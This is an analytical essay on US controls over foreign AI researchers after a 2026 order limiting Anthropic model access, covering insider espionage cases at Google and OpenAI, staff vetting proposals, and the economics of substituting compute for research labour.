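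These accounts all rely on one news outlet. They do not show which officials supported the proposal, how close it came to adoption, or whether it would have allowed exceptions for allied countries. The executive order that Trump signed lets developers voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly avoided licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic that covered foreign staff as well as customers. That does not prove that anyone was trying to revive the proposal, especially since the department exempted the staff two weeks later.

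### Effects on customers and on research

Most of the order's visible effects were on customers. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw, and they lost that access for more than two weeks. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that their products might send requests to the models automatically, and that foreign employees might be using the models through those products without anyone having planned it. European officials and other American allies complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

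The effect on research is harder to measure because Anthropic has not published how many of its researchers are foreign persons or what work they had to stop. Its foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. They could still use older models, and the letter did not forbid them to work on other projects. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported that there was confusion inside the company and that managers' explanations changed several times.

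The interruption apparently did not delay the company for long. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that an improved version, Fable 5.1, was generally available by 1 September, less than three months after the original. Fable 5.1 might have been ready a little sooner without the order, but an 18-day interruption is too short to show what a lasting rule would do.

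A lasting rule without an exemption for staff would have been far more serious. Foreign researchers could not have tested the models, studied their mistakes or used them to write code, and those who worked with the weights could not have used them to develop the next version. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could shut out some of the people needed to fix the security flaw. The terms of the June order made this possible, since Anthropic was building the new filter for Fable 5 while its foreign staff were still barred from that model.

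Getting foreign researchers access through licences would have been slow. If three laboratories each had 500 foreign researchers who needed access to a controlled model, they would have to file 1,500 applications at one per person. That is nearly as many as the 1,700 a year that the Bureau had expected from its whole October 2022 regulation on chips. The laboratories might also need to apply again for each new model, and Anthropic's next one arrived within three months.

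### Protecting secrets or halting development

The best argument for restricting foreign staff is that people without access to a model's weights cannot steal them. Weights are stored as a file, and a single employee with the right access could copy years of expensive work. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal describes growing concern in Washington about theft by insiders. It quotes a June letter in which Senator Jim Banks asked officials to consider how to protect weights from China and other adversaries. Banks also warned that models able to automate AI research could bring new kinds of risk. If such models do speed up research, a rival that stole one would gain some of the abilities of a research team as well as a product.

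Nationality is a poor basis for deciding whom to keep out. The order covered a British researcher on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with American permanent residence, although officials were worried about China. It also came too late to protect the tacit knowledge of people who had helped train Mythos 5, since they could explain their methods to a foreign laboratory without using the model again.

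Critics argued that such a rule would stop American AI development. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if other laboratories faced the same limits, developing frontier models would become unprofitable and might even be illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. A lasting ban on foreign customers could plausibly make development unprofitable, since companies pay for training by selling access around the world. The claim that development might be illegal goes too far, because the government could grant the licences the order required, and American citizens and permanent residents could have continued the work. Many foreign-born researchers are citizens or permanent residents, so a laboratory would lose fewer people than the high share of foreign-born researchers in American AI suggests.

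A laboratory that lost experienced researchers could fall well behind even if its work continued, because replacing them takes time and the remaining staff would have to take over unfamiliar projects. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. No figures yet show that this happened, and the quick exemption for Anthropic's staff gave them less reason to leave.

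Kahn also quotes Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration and called the order "simply cartoonish". Ball found it absurd to keep Britain from using American models while favouring exports of advanced chips to China. But he suggested that some people worried about AI's dangers might welcome the order because it could slow development. An industry-wide rule might well slow American laboratories, but an order against one company mostly gives its competitors an opportunity.

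### What has followed by December 2026

There is no public sign that the government has issued another order barring foreigners from an AI model, or a general rule barring foreign staff from frontier models. Another order could have escaped notice, though, because "is informed" letters, unlike ordinary regulations, are private. The June letter became known quickly because Anthropic had to explain why its models were no longer available. A letter covering only a laboratory's employees might attract much less attention.

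The government has continued to influence who gets new models first. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release to approved users, according to Semafor, and on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. The request concerned customers, and there is no indication that it excluded OpenAI's foreign staff. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, but Fable 5.1 is open to the public.

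Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether other developers would receive similar letters and whether any general control would go through public consultation. Kessler partly answered them at the July hearing. He said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, and that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary system.

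The closest thing to a general rule so far covers remote access to chips. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule depends on where a customer company has its headquarters, whereas the June order depended on each user's nationality.

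## Security vetting and clearances at US AI companies

The June 2026 order divided Anthropic's staff by citizenship and residence. Most American employers with sensitive technology instead try to judge people individually, through security clearances or their own vetting. A clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. An employer has to sponsor the applicant, and with rare exceptions only US citizens qualify. A company's own vetting is a check on employees and job candidates, and employment law limits it. Companies also restrict access by role, so a designer cannot open the file containing a model's weights, regardless of how trustworthy the designer is.

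The government has not classified most of what AI laboratories want to protect. Weights and training methods are usually trade secrets, so researchers don't need a clearance to work on them, and a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see them. Laboratories need cleared staff mainly for work with defence and intelligence agencies. A law that required clearances for all work on frontier models would exclude nearly every foreign researcher, as well as the permanent residents whom the June order did not restrict.

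### The Atomic Energy Act and the Oppenheimer hearing

The US Army checked the people who built the atomic bomb during the war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made such checks a permanent legal requirement. The act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made nearly all information about producing atomic weapons secret from its creation. Nobody could see this "restricted data" until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that their access would not endanger national security. The same rule applied to contractors, so universities and private companies had to keep new staff away from the work until they were approved.

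J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, became the Commission's leading scientific adviser. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman approved anyway. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of about two dozen charges. Nearly all concerned friends, relatives and donations connected with the Communist Party, mostly from before or during the war. The Commission had known about most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The last charge concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

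A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the government's lawyer could use classified documents that the defence could not see. The board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, partly because he had not supported the programme enthusiastically after Truman approved it. The Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, but for different reasons. It cited his associations and defects of character, above all his admitted lies to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and denied that his opinions had counted against him.

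Lying to a security officer would still count heavily against anyone who holds a clearance. But officials had known for years that J. Robert Oppenheimer had lied to one and kept clearing him, and they acted only after he had opposed a major weapons policy. Revoking his clearance also protected little, since it was due to expire the day after the Atomic Energy Commission's final vote. In 2022 the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

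Officials now decide clearances under 13 published guidelines, which cover topics such as foreign influence, debts and drug use. A person who loses a clearance can appeal within the government, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, judges have rarely been willing to review whether such a decision was right.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the software and hardware, including chips, that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. During this period Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company, Shanghai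 Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which Google's monitoring did not catch. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it look as though he was at work. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding said he only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The company discovered the earlier copying, which had gone on for a year, after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

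In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Each remaining count carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The court scheduled sentencing for 1 September, and by October Ding was appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

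On 19 October the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a Chinese start-up investor called MiraclePlus, and on three of MiraclePlus's related funds and businesses. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. No reported evidence suggests that Zhisuan built the promised supercomputer. It would also have needed a great many chips, which Ding could not supply by copying documents. The case strongly suggests that one employee can take a large amount of AI technology, but it gives little reason to think that China gained much from it.

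### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a hidden recorder in a conference room its executives used. The device was plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper. The FBI had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He faces up to five years in prison and has not yet stood trial (Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026)).

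The recorder was apparently home-made. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a voice-activated recorder that would encrypt its recordings. Security cameras filmed him in the room on 5 October, and OpenAI's staff found another recorder in a bag with his wallet. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators later found dozens of recordings, some from September or earlier, with AI transcripts sorted by date and subject. Investigators said many of the recorded discussions might contain trade secrets. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox.

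It is much less clear whom the recordings were for. Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to the country. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors in court, a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the US after his arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

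Alfozan's lawyers replied that his one-way ticket to Riyadh was normal for him, since 96 of the 138 flights he had booked since 2021 were one-way. They also said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). Judge Alex Tse, who had first kept him in custody, released him in November on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Alfozan had to pay half the bond himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)).

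The day after Tse's ruling, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi officials and the royal family gave him a reason to flee. A hearing on their request was due on 3 December. On the public evidence, a foreign government may have wanted the recordings, or an engineer considering a job in Saudi Arabia may have made them on his own to become more valuable there.

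Rules based on nationality would not have stopped Alfozan. He had been a permanent resident since 2020, so export law did not treat him as a foreign person, and an order like the one to Anthropic would not have covered him. A background check at hiring might not have stopped either man. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files, and prosecutors have quoted a message from the Saudi royal sent ten months after OpenAI hired Alfozan.

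### Warnings in Congress and new security staff

At a hearing on 21 July, three months before Alfozan's arrest, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were doing too little to protect AI companies from spies (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that make frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed the shift of resources from tracking Chinese spies to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one it ordered for quantum research.

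The hearing is better evidence of official concern than of how many spies work at the laboratories. The best-known recent accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, which doesn't require anyone inside the American company, so better staff vetting wouldn't stop it.

The companies have been hiring people to watch for insider threats. Constantin (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI hides parts of its offices behind "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied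 for jobs there and would continue to. None of the companies has published how many people do this work, so the scale of the increase is uncertain.

OpenAI's staff had complained about security for years. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity used to offer some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict limits, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. In August 2026 a senior executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Having to divert so many staff helps explain why OpenAI might have delayed this work. Will DePue, a researcher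 who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

### A graduated scheme for access

Khawam and Schnabel, who had earlier argued that a model's answers can be controlled technology, proposed in Just Security in July 2026 that laboratories vet each person according to the harm their access could cause. For most employees, laboratories would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether those models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would go through a deeper review. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

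The middle level of review covers "substantive contacts", the arms-export rules' term for regular travel to certain countries and personal or business ties there. For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel would borrow from the government's clearance guidelines, adding a detailed questionnaire and checks throughout employment. Continuing checks would have been more likely than a single check to reveal Ding's second job.

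All this would form part of a technology control plan, which the Commerce Department expects to cover management's commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and the company's review of its own compliance. Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the information security part to AI. A chipmaker can record who opened a stored file, but a model can produce sensitive information that was not in any file, so they would have laboratories log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The logs would discourage misuse, help detect it, and give the company a record if it had to report a violation.

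Three invented employees show how the scheme would work.

| Employee | Access needed | Checks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French designer on a work visa | Public products and office software | Immigration status and restricted-party lists | No access to unreleased models |
| Chinese biologist on a work visa | An unreleased model, to test its safety | Review of foreign contacts, and an export licence where the work requires one | No part in some weapons-related tests, and logs of every question and answer |
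| American engineer | The servers that store the weights | Detailed questionnaire, foreign ties, finances and continuing checks | Access only to the systems the job requires, with logs of use |

The American engineer goes through the heaviest checks because a stolen copy of the weights would do the most damage. The biologist can still do much of her job, although the June order would have cut her off from the model completely. The arms-export rules restrict her more than the ordinary export rules do, because government policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory cannot always predict whether a model's answer will count as military data, so Khawam and Schnabel would keep her out of tests designed to produce such answers. If she was hired for those tests, she would lose the main part of her work.

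The levels of access would have done little to stop the recorder at OpenAI, which picked up conversations in a room. Preventing such recording requires locked doors, searches for devices, and colleagues who notice when someone is in the wrong place.

### California law and federal help

Most leading laboratories have their headquarters in California, where employment law makes confidential checks difficult. If an employer pays an outside investigator to report on someone's character or background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because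 they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

Federal law also generally bars employers from treating permanent residents or refugees worse than citizens because of their status, even when the employers are trying to comply with export rules. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a Justice Department case over extra documents it had demanded from permanent residents. A laboratory that closely investigated everyone born abroad to comply with export rules could therefore violate the law against discrimination.

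National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June 2026, may help companies vet staff. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing their most advanced models, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible kinds of help. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. They also propose that Congress override the California procedures for a small set of defined jobs and leave the rest of the state's protections in place.

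Such an arrangement would solve the company's problem partly by removing a protection for employees. A researcher might lose an important job because of a mistaken intelligence report that neither the researcher nor the employer had seen. Oppenheimer's lawyers faced a similar difficulty, but he at least received a list of charges and a hearing. The memorandum would be much easier to defend if the government told people the general grounds for a negative recommendation and let an independent official review the evidence. The partnerships are voluntary, so companies can refuse the help.

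More demanding proposals aim for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A laboratory at that level could plausibly stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. The Security Level 5 Task Force has drafted a standard that, like Khawam and Schnabel's scheme, combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls. A laboratory at this level has to assume that a state may place or recruit someone inside it, so no single employee should be able to copy the weights, even one who did well in vetting.

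### How many innocent people vetting would flag

If spies are rare, even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, including five spies, and its check detects 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The check would flag about four spies and 100 innocent people. These numbers rest on assumptions, since nobody knows how many spies the laboratories employ.

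- Spies flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Innocent people flagged: 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100
- Chance that a flagged person is a spy: 4 ÷ 104 ≈ 4 percent

The laboratory would have to investigate 104 people to find four spies, and would still miss one. If it dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 25 innocent employees for each spy it caught.

The assumed error rate is also optimistic. In 2003 the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for the lie detector tests that some agencies give their staff. It assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. A test that caught eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent employees, or about 16 percent. At that rate, the laboratory with 5,000 staff would flag about 800 innocent employees.

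Khawam and Schnabel's levels reduce the problem by limiting the deepest checks to a few people. If 200 employees have access to the weights and one is a spy, the check in the first example would flag about four innocent people and have an 80 percent chance of catching the spy. If everyone flagged in the full laboratory went through a second, independent check, about three spies and two innocent people would still be flagged. But real checks are seldom independent. An engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every year may fail both a questionnaire and an interview for the same harmless reason.

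The false alarms would therefore fall mainly on people with family abroad, as the weak cases of the China Initiative did. The harm depends on how the company responds. A private conversation and a closer look at the logs may give an innocent person an uncomfortable afternoon, but a six-month suspension from a frontier project could badly damage their career. Colleagues who also have family abroad would notice the suspension.

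### Dissent and the dismissals at OpenAI

Vetting and secrecy rules can also affect people whom nobody suspects of spying. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information.

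The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

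Both sides could be partly right. A safety researcher may have good reasons to tell an outside evaluator about a problem and still share more than the rules allow, and a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. Without seeing the messages to METR and the rules that applied to them, outsiders cannot tell how serious any violation was, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed other staff for the same conduct.

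The Oppenheimer case raised a similar doubt. He had told lies that his opponents could cite, but the timing made the government appear to be punishing him for his advice. The Commission at least published its reasons and a transcript of nearly a thousand pages, so historians could later judge the decision. A private company has no duty to publish either, and most employees in California have no right to a hearing before their employer dismisses them.

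Graduated vetting could make this problem worse. Safety researchers test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, so they would face deeper checks than most colleagues, and their employer could read everything they asked the models. A manager who disliked their findings could limit their access on security grounds without dismissing anyone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR.

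Laboratories could reduce the danger by agreeing in writing, before testing begins, what their researchers may tell an evaluator and who settles disputes. Someone outside the research managers' chain of command should decide whether to withdraw a person's access, and should have to give reasons. These rules would also help security staff, because a researcher with a permitted way to raise concerns has less reason to send confidential files outside the company.

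## The effect on capability, compared with chip controls

No control on researchers has yet reduced a rival's AI capability by an amount outsiders could measure. Chip controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, although China's best models are only a little behind. The two kinds of control differ in effect partly because chips are easier to find, count and withhold than people. The rest of the difference depends on how well a laboratory can manage with fewer researchers or fewer chips.

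### Four properties of compute, applied to people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute a good target for policy: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies supply it. The paper rates compute high on all four, and talent low on quantifiability and medium on the rest. These ratings are judgements, but the history of controls on people mostly supports them.

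A large AI data centre is easy to detect. It can hold tens of thousands of chips, cover several football fields and use as much electricity as a town. The research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia largely from satellite images. Such images cannot show what the chips are doing, however, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a duty on suppliers to identify their customers. Researchers are visible when they publish, but the best laboratories publish little, and the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen worked under false names.

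Whoever holds a chip can also easily stop others from using it by unplugging it. A country can bar a researcher from its own laboratories, but to keep that researcher out of a rival's, it usually needs an exit control on people inside its borders or a rule that applies to its citizens abroad.

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The measure leaves out memory and networking, but no measure of research talent is even this good. Citation counts favour older scientists and vary between fields, and a headcount gives Moonshot's founder the same weight as any other returning graduate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers on how much talent matters. Their median guess was that a laboratory staffed entirely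 by people as good as its best employee would progress six times as fast as one staffed by people as good as its median employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, the number of visas a government has refused is a very poor measure of the effect on a rival.

The supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of companies. In 2020 TSMC produced about 90 percent of the most advanced chips made for outside customers. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The supply of researchers is also fairly concentrated, since more than half of the leading ones took their first degree in China. But that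 favours China, whereas the most important chip suppliers are in the United States or in places friendly to it.

Another difference, at least as important, is that a researcher whom the United States turns away can work for a Chinese laboratory, whereas a chip that Nvidia may not sell to China goes to another customer. The nearest equivalent for chips is that Chinese laboratories then buy more from Huawei, which gains money and experience.

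A government also cannot take back knowledge once someone has shared it. If Liang Mong-song left SMIC, the engineers he trained there would keep what they had learned. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a laboratory has to keep buying them, and the supplier's government can block sales of each new generation. It can also cut off access to rented chips immediately.

### How far compute can replace researchers

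The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For AI research, it is the percentage by which a laboratory would raise its ratio of compute to researchers if researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the laboratory. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

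Suppose that research output depends equally on compute (*C*) and research labour (*L*), both measured as shares of what the laboratory started with. With an elasticity of σ, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × *C*^r + ½ × *L*^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of *C* × *L*. If the laboratory keeps all its compute but loses 90 percent of its research labour, *L* is 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is then 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 10), or about 18 percent of the original level.

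| Elasticity | Output after losing 90% of research labour | Output after losing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 95% |
| 1 | 32% | 95% |
| 2 | 43% | 95% |

The elasticity matters a great deal if a laboratory loses nearly all its researchers, but hardly at all if it loses a tenth of them. Actual controls on people have caused losses much closer to a tenth. For losses that small, the relative importance of labour and compute matters more. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of what leading laboratories spend on research. If companies divide their money sensibly, each input's share of spending roughly matches its contribution to output. With a weight of one third on labour and an elasticity of 1, losing 10 percent of the researchers reduces output by about 3 percent.

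A complete American ban could have affected at most 30 percent of DeepSeek's researchers. If the company had lost all of them and replaced none, its research output would have fallen by about 11 percent, by the same calculation. The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, so the loss would have been larger if those who left included the people who set the direction of the work. The loss would have been smaller if DeepSeek had hired replacements in China, which it probably could have done.

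In the equal-weights example, losing 90 percent of compute would do exactly as much damage as losing 90 percent of labour, so the example does not itself favour chip controls. Chip controls have the advantage because a government can block a large share of a rival's chip supply, while no visa policy could remove most of China's researchers.

The elasticity also determines whether the two kinds of control reinforce each other. Chip controls make controls on people less useful if compute and researchers are complements, and more useful if they are substitutes. For example, a laboratory that chip controls have already reduced to a tenth of its compute might then lose half its researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, its remaining output would fall by only about 8 percent, compared with 33 percent at a laboratory with all its chips, because the researchers already lacked the compute to test their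 ideas. At an elasticity of 2, its remaining output would fall by about 40 percent, compared with 27 percent at a laboratory with all its chips, because it had been relying on its researchers to make up for the missing chips.

### Why the estimates disagree

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) started from an elasticity of 1 and tested whether other values fitted better. Economists' estimates for labour and physical capital in other industries are mostly below 1. Those Forethought collected correspond to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, with 0.7 for American manufacturing. Forethought's own guess for AI research is just below 1, because researchers who are short of compute can design better experiments, run smaller ones or stop bad ones early, while factories have fewer such options.

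*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity in AI. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how each company's compute per employee changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. It rose greatly, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

They then assumed that a laboratory needs experiments at close to full size, not just raw compute. Models grew enormously, so such an experiment needed much more compute in 2024 than in 2016, and its price rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the companies bought more compute because they had to, and the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers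 are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff counts included people who do no research. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they also had to assume that each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so it may have produced much of the near-zero result. Another estimate suggests that the ratio is wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments took the rest.

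Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the existing findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The effect probably also changes over time. Forethought notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses reorganise around whatever they have most of. A laboratory that suddenly loses staff may therefore suffer badly at first but less after a year or two. The same applies to a laboratory that loses chips, and some of the efficiency of Chinese models may come from this kind of adjustment.

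### When AI does more of the research

All these estimates treat research labour as human, which is less and less accurate. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A person also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

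*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested people and AI models on designing experiments, one of the skills that AI might be expected to take longest to match. The 24 human experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants worked on eight unpublished AI research problems, but only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 per attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the average human cost.

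The result is striking but limited. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, easily checked results. They also told everyone which problem to solve, although choosing a good problem may be what a leading researcher does best.

If AI can do research, a shortage of chips also reduces the supply of research labour. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this by adding the number of AI researchers that a laboratory's chips can run to its human staff. Take a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and agents that do the work of another 3,100, which is OpenAI's ratio if an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. Losing half the people would cut total research labour by 12 percent. Losing half the chips that run the agents would cut it by 38 percent, and a general shortage would also leave fewer chips for experiments. Today an hour of an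 agent's time is probably worth much less than an hour of a person's, so the example describes where laboratories are heading.

Chips could become far more important relative to human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. A developer without those chips could not then make up for them by hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI does not yet improve itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but is getting closer.

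Human researchers will not necessarily all lose importance at the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and treats them as complements, so the remaining human tasks can limit the pace of research overall. Losing an average programmer then matters less than before, but losing one of the few people who decide what to try may matter more. China's requirement that key staff get approval to travel suits that situation better than a broad American limit on students.

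Access to the best models may already matter more than access to the average engineer. On TasteVal, the compute efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that held for real research, a laboratory restricted to models three months older would need about twice the compute to make the same experimental progress. Final scores on the test improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so the disadvantage of using older models is probably smaller. A foreign researcher who lost access to the newest model under an order like the June one would fall further and further behind colleagues in the same laboratory who could still use it.

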